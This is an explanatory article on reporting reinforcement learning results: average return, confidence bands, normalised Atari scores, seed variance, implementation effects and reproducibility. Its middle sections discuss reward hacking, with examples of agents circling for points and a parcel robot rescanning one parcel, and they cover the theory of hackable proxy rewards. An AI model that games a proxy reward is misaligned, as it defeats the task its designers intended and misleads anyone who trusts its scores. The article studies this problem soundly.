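# How to report reinforcement learning results: average return, behaviour and reproducibility

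## Returns, learning curves and the sources of chance in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. They mostly present their results as a learning curve, a plot of average reward per episode against the amount of training.

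### From rewards to expected return

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small maze. The state is the agent's position, and each action moves the agent a short distance in some direction, with a little random noise. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step earns 0. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state until the attempt ends or reaches a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In larger tasks the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward.

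The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. For an episode of $T$ steps,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T .$$

In the maze this sum has an obvious defect. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps, the fastest possible route, gets a return of 1, and so does an agent that blunders about for 1,000 steps. Discounting repairs this by multiplying each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

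$$G_\gamma = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal on step 15 is worth about 0.87, on step 200 about 0.14, and on step 1,000 almost nothing.

Both sums vary from episode to episode, so theorists use their expected values, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$ and $J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_\gamma]$. Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes that might occur when the agent follows it. An average return reported in a paper is an estimate of $J(\pi)$ from a limited number of episodes.

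Training algorithms nearly always discount rewards, even where the real goal is the plain sum, and papers then usually report the plain sum. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested this practice on simulated robots with the popular algorithm PPO. They tried five discount factors from 0.95 to 1. The best was always below 1, and removing the discount usually lowered the undiscounted return. Discounting helped partly because distant rewards are noisy and discounting reduces that noise. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) raises the concern that the mismatch matters most where an agent must give up reward now for more reward much later. Patterson and colleagues advise treating a discount that only helps training as an internal setting of the algorithm, and leaving it out of the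 reported score. In the maze, the discount is part of the task itself, so they report the discounted return.

### How a learning curve is made

Researchers can measure returns in two ways. They can record the returns that the agent collects while it is learning, which include the effect of any random actions it takes to explore. Or they can pause training at intervals, freeze the policy and play separate test episodes. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) used the second method in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps and stopped every 250,000 steps to play 100 test episodes. The learning curves from the two methods can look alike, but an agent that explores recklessly throughout training will do badly on the first and may do very well on the second.

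Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, prefer returns from training for this reason, and propose averaging them over the last 100 episodes before fixed milestones. They also object to the common practice of testing the policy many times during training and publishing the best result. The highest of many noisy measurements is probably high partly by luck, so it overstates how good the policy is.

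Zhang and colleagues smooth their learning curves by plotting the average of the ten most recent episodes, a typical choice. How much smoothing matters depends on the algorithm. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares a new method with versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. Over the last 20 of 501 test points, the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and the task. The new method's was at most 0.6, but smoothed curves make the two look equally steady.

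Researchers then repeat the whole training several times, starting each run from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. At every point on the horizontal axis, they average the returns of all the runs and draw a line through the averages. This line can be much smoother than the curve of any single run. When Patterson and colleagues plotted the median run of a DQN experiment, it fluctuated far more than the mean curve.

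Readers most often go wrong with the shaded band around the line, because papers use it to show different quantities. Suppose ten runs have final returns with a standard deviation of 100 points. A band of one standard deviation extends 100 points either side of the mean. A band of one standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, extends 32 points. A 95% confidence interval from Student's t-distribution multiplies that standard error by 2.26 and extends 72 points. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation band would still extend about 100 points, but the confidence interval would extend only about 6. This is because the standard deviation measures how much the runs differ, while the confidence interval shows how precisely they estimate the mean and narrows towards zero as runs are added, however much they vary.

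Published papers use different measures of spread. Nagarajan and colleagues shade one standard deviation over five runs, and Zhang and colleagues shade one standard error over 30. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) shades from the lowest to the highest of three seeds and warns that this range is not a confidence interval. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the middle half of the results from 30 seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, draws the same comparison twice to show how the number of runs affects a confidence band. With three seeds, the bands overlapped for most of training and left the ranking of the methods unresolved. The half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five.

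### Mountain Car and the horizontal axis

The amount of training can mean the number of episodes or the number of steps, and the learning curve can look very different depending on which is used. In Mountain Car, a classic test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps.

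Patterson and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents, one that needs 10,000 steps to finish its first episode and another that needs a few hundred. A plot of return against episodes puts both agents' second episodes at the same point on the horizontal axis, even though the slow agent starts that episode with 10,000 steps of experience, and probably as many network updates, while the quick one starts it with a few hundred. The slow agent may therefore look like the better learner from then on. They suggest plotting against steps instead and giving each step the return of its episode, so that the slow agent's first episode appears as a long flat stretch at −10,000.

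The average return also depends on whether it is taken over episodes or steps. In a run with one episode of 10,000 steps followed by fifty episodes of 200 steps, the mean return over episodes is about −392. The mean over steps is −5,100, because the first episode takes up half of the training steps.

Atari games often have the opposite bias, because better play makes episodes longer. If training is budgeted in episodes, the agent that improves first gets more training data. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend setting the budget in game frames. The usual 200 million frames amount to about 38 days of play.

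Time limits also distort returns. Early versions of Mountain Car let the first episode run for thousands of steps, while a later, widely used version stops every episode at 200, so no return can fall below −200. When Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm under limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the short limits gave much better average returns and much less spread between runs.

### Where chance enters

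Nagarajan and colleagues list five sources of chance in training:

- the random initial weights of the neural network;
- the random actions that the agent takes to explore;
- the random selection of past experience for each update;
- the environment, if its responses are partly random;
- the graphics processor, which by default does not always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way.

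The last of these has a negligible effect at first, but the effect grows because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. A tiny numerical difference eventually changes one action, which leads to different experience, which changes the network further. In the Breakout experiments, the researchers fixed all five sources and got identical networks from repeated runs. They then let one source vary at a time, and in every case the runs drifted further apart as training went on, even when that source was the graphics processor. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that physical robots add more sources, such as sensor delays, and criticises many researchers for neither controlling these factors nor reporting how they handled them.

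### Three levels of averaging

A published average often combines three kinds of average, and different things vary in each.

At the lowest level, researchers average over rollouts, which are episodes played by one policy after its training has ended. The network stays the same, but the starting state, the environment's random responses and any randomness in the policy's own choices can vary. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) calls a policy reproducible if its performance stays similar from rollout to rollout. Extra rollouts add no information if nothing varies between them. Without added randomness, 100 Breakout episodes with a policy that always takes its top-rated action would be identical, so Nagarajan and colleagues had to construct 100 different starting positions.

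The average over runs describes the training algorithm, since each seed produces a different network. Runs and test episodes are easy to confuse when counting evidence. Testing each of five runs for 100 episodes gives 500 returns but only five trained policies, so the sample size for a claim about the algorithm is five. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the spread across runs separately from the spread across episodes of a single trained policy. They also measure swings over time within a single run.

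An average over tasks combines results from problems that differ in difficulty and units of score. Chan and colleagues avoid adding scores in different units by ranking the algorithms on each task and averaging the ranks. Most papers instead rescale the scores, in ways that depend on the test bed.

### Atari games, simulated robots and normalised scores

The Arcade Learning Environment, one of the two test beds that dominate this literature, offers about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The agent usually sees only the screen, its actions are joystick movements, and its return is the game score. Machado and colleagues caution that a high score does not always mean progress in the game, because some agents circle endlessly to collect small rewards, an example of what researchers now call reward hacking.

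The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent could also score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To show this, Machado and colleagues ran a deliberately crude memorising program on the game Asterix. It averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. The memorising program's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

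The other test bed is a set of robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent applies forces to the joints of a simulated body, often to make it run. Its actions are continuous, whereas an Atari agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. Episodes commonly stop after 1,000 steps.

For Atari, the standard rescaling is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}} .$$

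A human-normalized score of 0 means the agent plays no better than random, and 1 means it matches the human reference, which comes from professional game testers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the usual reference values. In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent that beats random play by 144 points scores 144 / (30.5 − 1.7) = 5.0. In Private Eye, random play averages 24.9 and the human 69,571.3, so the same 144-point margin gives a score of 0.002.

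That range is a problem for any average over games, since one game with a small denominator can dominate the average. Some papers therefore prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the test bed, tried dividing by the random score alone and got normalised values in the thousands for Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing. It also noted that human reference scores have problems. A score of 1 means parity with particular testers, who may be far from the best players. For MuJoCo, which has no human reference score, *ANO* (2026) uses the score of an established algorithm, TD3, instead.

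### Three senses of reproducibility

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, calls reproducibility "a confused terminology". Nagarajan and colleagues use "replicability" to mean an exact repeat with the same numbers, and "reproducibility" to mean the same qualitative result under slightly different conditions. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses "reproducible" for a repeat with the same data and tools, and "replicable" for one with different data. Whichever terms are used, there are three separate claims to distinguish.

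In one sense, a result is reproducible if the same code and the same seed give the same numbers. With *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on a robot simulator, five runs of a hovering task from one seed produced the same final return, 18.43, and identical networks at every checkpoint. Exact repetition helps researchers find bugs and investigate surprising results, but the numbers may not match on another machine. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different graphics processors and software, and got two different curves. Gundersen would not count a rerun on the same hardware as reproduction, because it means "only that someone else pushes a button".

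Another claim is that new seeds lead to the same conclusion, for instance that one algorithm beats another. The numbers will still differ. When the *GzDRL* experiment used five different seeds, no two checkpoints matched. Repeating a run exactly is no evidence for this claim, because the repeat would reproduce a result that was due to a lucky seed.

The most demanding claim is that an independent implementation, written by someone else from the published description, leads to the same conclusion when the experiment is run again. This is closest to Gundersen's definition, which requires that independent investigators be able to reach the same conclusions from the original team's documentation. The attempt can fail even when the original finding is sound. For example, Gundersen cites a team that tried to reproduce the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found that the first paper left out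 several necessary details. An attempt can also fail because the published result depended on a feature of the original code that nobody thought to mention. Sharing the code makes a repeat easier, but a second team that reuses it also inherits any such feature. Gundersen therefore holds that a result gains generality when the second team reuses less of the first team's work.

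## What an average return can and cannot say about a policy

Two policies can have the same average return for very different reasons. Suppose three robots deliver parcels in an office building. The designers give a robot 1 point each time it scans a parcel, assuming it will scan each parcel once, on delivery. They deduct 40 points if it falls down the stairs.

Robot A delivers ten parcels in every episode and earns 10. Robot B takes a faster route past the stairs and delivers twelve parcels in every episode, but in 5% of episodes it then falls and ends with 12 − 40 = −28. Its expected return is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−28) = 10. Robot C scans one parcel ten times and delivers nothing, but also earns 10 in every episode.

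Reporting the whole distribution of returns distinguishes A from B, since A's returns have a standard deviation of 0 and B's have a standard deviation of 8.7. A lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, would also separate them. Both methods need enough test episodes, because B has a 36% chance of completing 20 episodes without falling, and it would then appear to average 12 and beat A. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires 59 episodes.

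Running more episodes cannot separate A from C by their returns. Both earn 10 every time, so they have the same mean, worst case and any other statistic that uses only returns. Adding up the rewards removes the difference between them. Finding it requires a separate count, in this case of deliveries, which is a simple behaviour measure.

### When expected return ranks policies correctly

A defender of average return can reply that the reward is wrong in both cases. If a fall costs the company more than 40 deliveries are worth, the designers should deduct more for it. With a deduction of 60 points, B's expected return drops to 12 − 0.05 × 60 = 9, below A's. If the company cares about deliveries and not scans, the designers should reward deliveries, and C would then earn 0. Once the reward covers everything the company wants, including its attitude to risk, the policy with the higher expected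 return is better.

This is a strong argument, and it has a long history in economics. In the 18th century, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people might maximise the expected value of "utility" instead of money, with any dislike of risk built into the utility scale. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the corresponding claim for reinforcement learning, now known as the reward hypothesis. He argued that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

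Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
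- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third distribution Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$, and the distribution with the higher expected utility is always the preferred one. But $u$ scores whole histories, while a reward in reinforcement learning normally depends only on the latest observation and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step $t$ is added to the front of two histories. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only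 on $t$. The utility of a history $h$ with $t$ in front of it is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is a reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The researchers prove that a reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, and they have formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean.

Some goals that sound reasonable fail these conditions. Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible but rules out any policy that falls in more than 2% of episodes. It then prefers A to B. Now suppose a lottery before each episode gives the robot a 30% chance of working and otherwise leaves it idle. B now falls in 1.5% of episodes, which is within the limit, and delivers 3.6 parcels on average, compared with 3 for A. The company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits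 of this kind can also violate continuity.

Penalising variance also causes problems. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an episode starts with a random reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the second strategy scores higher once the multiple exceeds 2. But the agent must remember the first reward to follow this strategy, and no reward based only on the latest step makes it the best choice. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. The penalty also conflicts with independence. With the same multiple, it ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but a certain 0 above an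 even chance of 0 or 1.

Other goals cannot be expressed as a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest step. One of its examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does, the two acceptable policies together collect each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

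None of these objections applies to robot C, because a preference for more deliveries meets all five conditions. A correct reward therefore exists, but the designers used a different one. The theorem guarantees that some reward expresses any preference meeting the conditions, but not that the designers chose that reward. Expected return ranks policies correctly when it is computed from the true reward, whereas a learning curve shows the return under the proxy reward.

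### Hackable pairs of reward functions

How far can the two rankings diverge? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions in the same environment. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

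$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves one return and worsens the other. Robots A and C don't quite meet this definition because their proxy returns are equal. If C scanned its parcel eleven times, it would get a higher proxy return than A while delivering fewer parcels, and the pair of rewards would be hackable.

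The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but less under the true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot's policy is deterministic, so that it either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

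The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an "open set", which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions according to the current state, the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so ignoring bad or very random policies does not avoid the problem.

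*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again with a more general argument that makes the reason easier to see. At any policy, each return increases fastest in a particular direction in the space of action probabilities. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, the two returns rank all policies identically. This argument requires that policies can be changed slightly in every direction, which is impossible within a finite set. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always has some useful proxy that is neither hackable nor equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper adds a condition they missed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

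The same paper applies the argument to simulators. Unless a simulator ranks policies exactly as reality does, or one of the two ranks all policies equally, some policy has a higher expected return than another in simulation and a lower one in reality. For simulators, the paper also bounds the size of these reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, a standard measure of distance. By the paper's simplest bound, one policy cannot beat another by more than 10 points in simulation and also lose to it by more than 10 points in reality, on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

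### From hackable to hacked

The theorem is about which policies exist in a set, but training visits only a few of them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. They observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, but the existence of such a policy would still make the rewards hackable.

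The assumption that the set of policies contains an open set can fail for neural networks. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a policy has $S(A-1)$ free probabilities. When there are far more states than network weights, as in most Atari games, the policies that a network can represent form a lower-dimensional subset of that space, which contains no open set. The theorem does not cover such subsets, and Skalse and colleagues give examples in which a useful unhackable proxy exists and others in which none does. Their proofs also require finitely many states and actions, which excludes simulated robots with continuous movements. For a neural network, the theorem is therefore a reason for caution about proxies in general, but it cannot settle whether a particular proxy is safe.

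Later work narrows the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition particularly strict, and in one result applies it to only two policies, the optimal policy for a corrected reward and a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. This definition is closer to what an engineer would want to know, but it requires choosing a base policy and measuring the true reward.

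This kind of comparison also shows how much harm a policy does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical results usually measure performance against the best possible policy, which groups merely suboptimal policies with disastrous ones. They propose comparing a policy's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. By that standard, robot C is useless but harmless if nobody else would have delivered the parcels.

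### Why improving a proxy first helps and later harms

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how this happens during training. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

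$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ is $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$, where $\eta^\pi$ gives the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. The dot product multiplies each frequency by the corresponding reward and sums the results. Each policy is then a point $\eta^\pi$, and each reward function is a direction $R$ in the same space. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Maximising the expected return means finding a point in the polytope that lies farthest in the direction of $R$.

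A two-dimensional example shows how training can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The proxy reward points straight up, the true reward points 60° to the right of vertical, and both have length 1. Training starts in the interior and moves straight up. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy return and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true return, so at first both improve. The path then meets an edge that runs up and to the left at 60° from vertical, and the proxy return can grow further only if the path follows this edge. Each unit along the edge adds 0.5 to the proxy return but changes the true return by cos 120° = −0.5, because the path now points 120° away from the true reward.

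The learning curve rises throughout because it plots only the proxy. It rises more slowly at the edge, but learning curves usually flatten as training goes on, so the slowdown is not a clear warning.

The true return does not always fall. If the true reward had pointed 60° to the left instead, the true return would have risen twice as fast after the turn. In a larger polytope, the path meets many faces and may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that these turns take the path of steepest ascent further and further from the proxy's direction. This makes a fall in the true return more likely late in training, and also when the angle between the two rewards is large.

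Other work confirms that the true reward can follow differently shaped curves as an imperfect proxy is optimised. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives every output the wrong value but still ranks them all correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the use of a proxy score to select a language model's outputs. It proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in only one direction as selection becomes stronger or reverses direction exactly once.

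### The early-stopping rule

The designers do not know which way the true reward points. Karwowski and colleagues assume that they at least know a maximum angle $\theta$ between the true reward and the proxy. Training should then stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert .$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance travelled through the polytope, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy vector, excluding any part that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Equivalently, training stops when its next step would point more than $90° - \theta$ away from the proxy, because that step would lower the return under at least one reward within the permitted angle. In the drawing, $\theta = 60°$, so the limit is 30°. The step along the edge points 60° away from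 the proxy, so training stops at the edge, just before the true return starts to drop.

The rule stops training even when the true reward would have kept rising, so it can lose reward. In small test environments, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than $\theta$. If the optimiser's gain per unit of distance does not shrink steadily, training may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids the fall in true reward.

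The angle is the hardest thing to supply. In a comment on the researchers' blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If the proxy return of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, the policy with the best proxy return has a true return within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Serious failures happen when the proxy stops being even roughly right, as when a bounty on dead snakes leads people to farm snakes. Similarly, scans match deliveries perfectly while a robot works normally, but stop tracking them at all when it scans repeatedly.

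One of the researchers replied that their angle $\theta$ weights all states and actions equally, so two rewards can look close in ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The reply is fair, but it means designers cannot estimate $\theta$ by watching ordinary episodes. They would have to evaluate the true reward on behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through this polytope. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow such a path only roughly, and training a neural network changes its occupancy measure only indirectly, through the weights. The geometry convincingly explains how a fall can happen, but it does not predict when one will occur in a large network. The stopping rule also needs an estimate of the occupancy measure at every step, which takes a lot of computation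 in large environments.

### A small error with the worst possible result

A nearly correct proxy does not always lead to a nearly correct policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a three-state counterexample in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If we adapt it to a parcel robot, the states are a waiting area, a loading dock and a delivery. Waiting earns 0, a step at the dock earns −1 and a delivery earns 20. When the robot tries to reach the dock from the waiting area, it has, say, a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding at each step. From the dock it can go straight on to a delivery, which returns it to the waiting area.

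The best policy completes a cycle in about 52 steps and averages 19/52, or 0.37 per step. Suppose the designers regard loading as progress and reward it with +1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, the same cycle would average 21/52, or 0.40, but a robot that stays at the dock forever would average 1. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore never delivers anything, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

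Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment this sensitive. High-reward states are hard to revisit, and some low-reward states are easy to revisit and lead to high reward later. The result assumes that training finds the optimal policy for the proxy, and the proof covers only this example. But the error in the reward is easy to make. Designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Reward functions learned from human choices can contain the same error, because people tend to choose a situation partly for what they expect it to lead to.

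## Experiments that repeat the same training run

A researcher who claims that one algorithm beats another assumes that the result would hold with new seeds, and that another programmer's version of the same algorithm would score about the same. Both assumptions are easy to test, but the tests take a lot of compute. The researcher trains the same agent many times and changes only the seed, the code or one setting.

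### Two groups of five seeds

In an early and much-cited test of this kind, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained simulated robots with four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR). Most of their tests used two MuJoCo robots: Hopper, which has one leg and falls over easily, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with much more stable dynamics. They averaged each result over five runs of 2 million steps.

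"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" isolates the effect of the seed by training TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with otherwise identical settings. It then divides the ten runs into two groups of five and plots the average of each group. The two learning curves differ clearly. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave t = 9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. A reader who saw the two curves labelled as different algorithms could easily conclude that one was better.

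This is less unusual than the p-value suggests. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division has a 1 in 126 chance of coming up at random, whereas p = 0.0016 implies about 1 in 600. The researchers also report only one division, so their experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often. Misleading results were still a serious problem for the field, because some papers of the time averaged fewer than five runs and others reported only the best few of a larger number.

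The hovering experiment with *GzDRL* shows the effect of the seed more cleanly, because runs from the same seed were identical. Five runs from different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. The researchers kept the environment's seed and the test episodes the same, so this variation comes only from the learning algorithm's random choices.

### The same algorithm in different code

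Henderson and colleagues also compared public implementations of the same algorithm with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, TRPO's original code reached an average return of 1,939 (standard error 140), the version in the research library rllab reached 834 (317), and the version in OpenAI's Baselines library reached 205 (256). The gap between the highest and the lowest is unlikely to be due to chance. Three implementations of DDPG, also on HalfCheetah, scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573.

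No TRPO implementation is best in every environment. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored 2,828, the original 2,674 and rllab's 1,303. On HalfCheetah, a researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm beats TRPO can compare it with an implementation that scores 205 or one that scores 1,939, perhaps without realizing there is a choice.

Settings that papers often leave out can matter even more. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with a policy network of two hidden layers of 64 units each, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, which other papers commonly used. The researchers say a larger network may need a different learning rate or a different limit on the size of each update, so changing one setting alone can make a good algorithm score poorly.

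These results raise an awkward question about PPO itself, which its inventors presented as an improvement on TRPO. Both algorithms limit how far each update can move the policy, because their estimate of what will improve the return is reliable only for small changes. TRPO does this with an explicit constraint. PPO "clips" the quantity it maximises, so that changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion does not increase that quantity any further.

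Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine further features in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions. The code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, for example, and rescales the agent's observations. On some tasks it also lowers the learning rate as training goes on. None of these features depends on clipping, and most could be added to TRPO without much change. The researchers therefore built the two missing combinations, PPO without the extra features and TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

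| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the extra features and TRPO without them. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, PPO then leads by 501 points. The lead shrinks to 242 points when both algorithms have the features. When neither has them, TRPO is 56 points ahead, which is within the margin of error. On Humanoid, TRPO leads by 224 points when both have the features.

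Engstrom and colleagues summarise the table by taking the largest difference that each kind of change makes. Switching the algorithm changes the return by at most 242, 99 and 224 points on the three tasks, and adding the features changes it by at most 557, 421 and 444. Taking the larger of two differences could exaggerate an inconsistent effect, but the features still have a larger effect than the algorithm if we average the two differences instead. The averages are 149, 73 and 156 points for the algorithm, and 408, 397 and 288 for the features.

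The design favours TRPO in one respect, because the researchers searched for its best combination of extra features but kept PPO's standard combination. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may therefore come from tuning. They also tested PPO with clipping removed and the extra features tuned. On all three tasks, this version scored higher than PPO with clipping but no extra features, and on Humanoid it did as well as standard PPO. The clipping PPO is known for was therefore less important than the extra features, which its paper hardly described.

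### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Five or even ten runs are too few to show how results are distributed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Eleven tasks came from MuJoCo's standard set and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which is built on the same simulator. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over every episode of training, so a run that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if both finish at the same level.

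The scores formed three kinds of distribution. On some tasks they roughly followed a bell curve. On others they had one peak with a long tail to one side, usually because a minority of runs did much worse or much better than the rest. On a third group they had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not.

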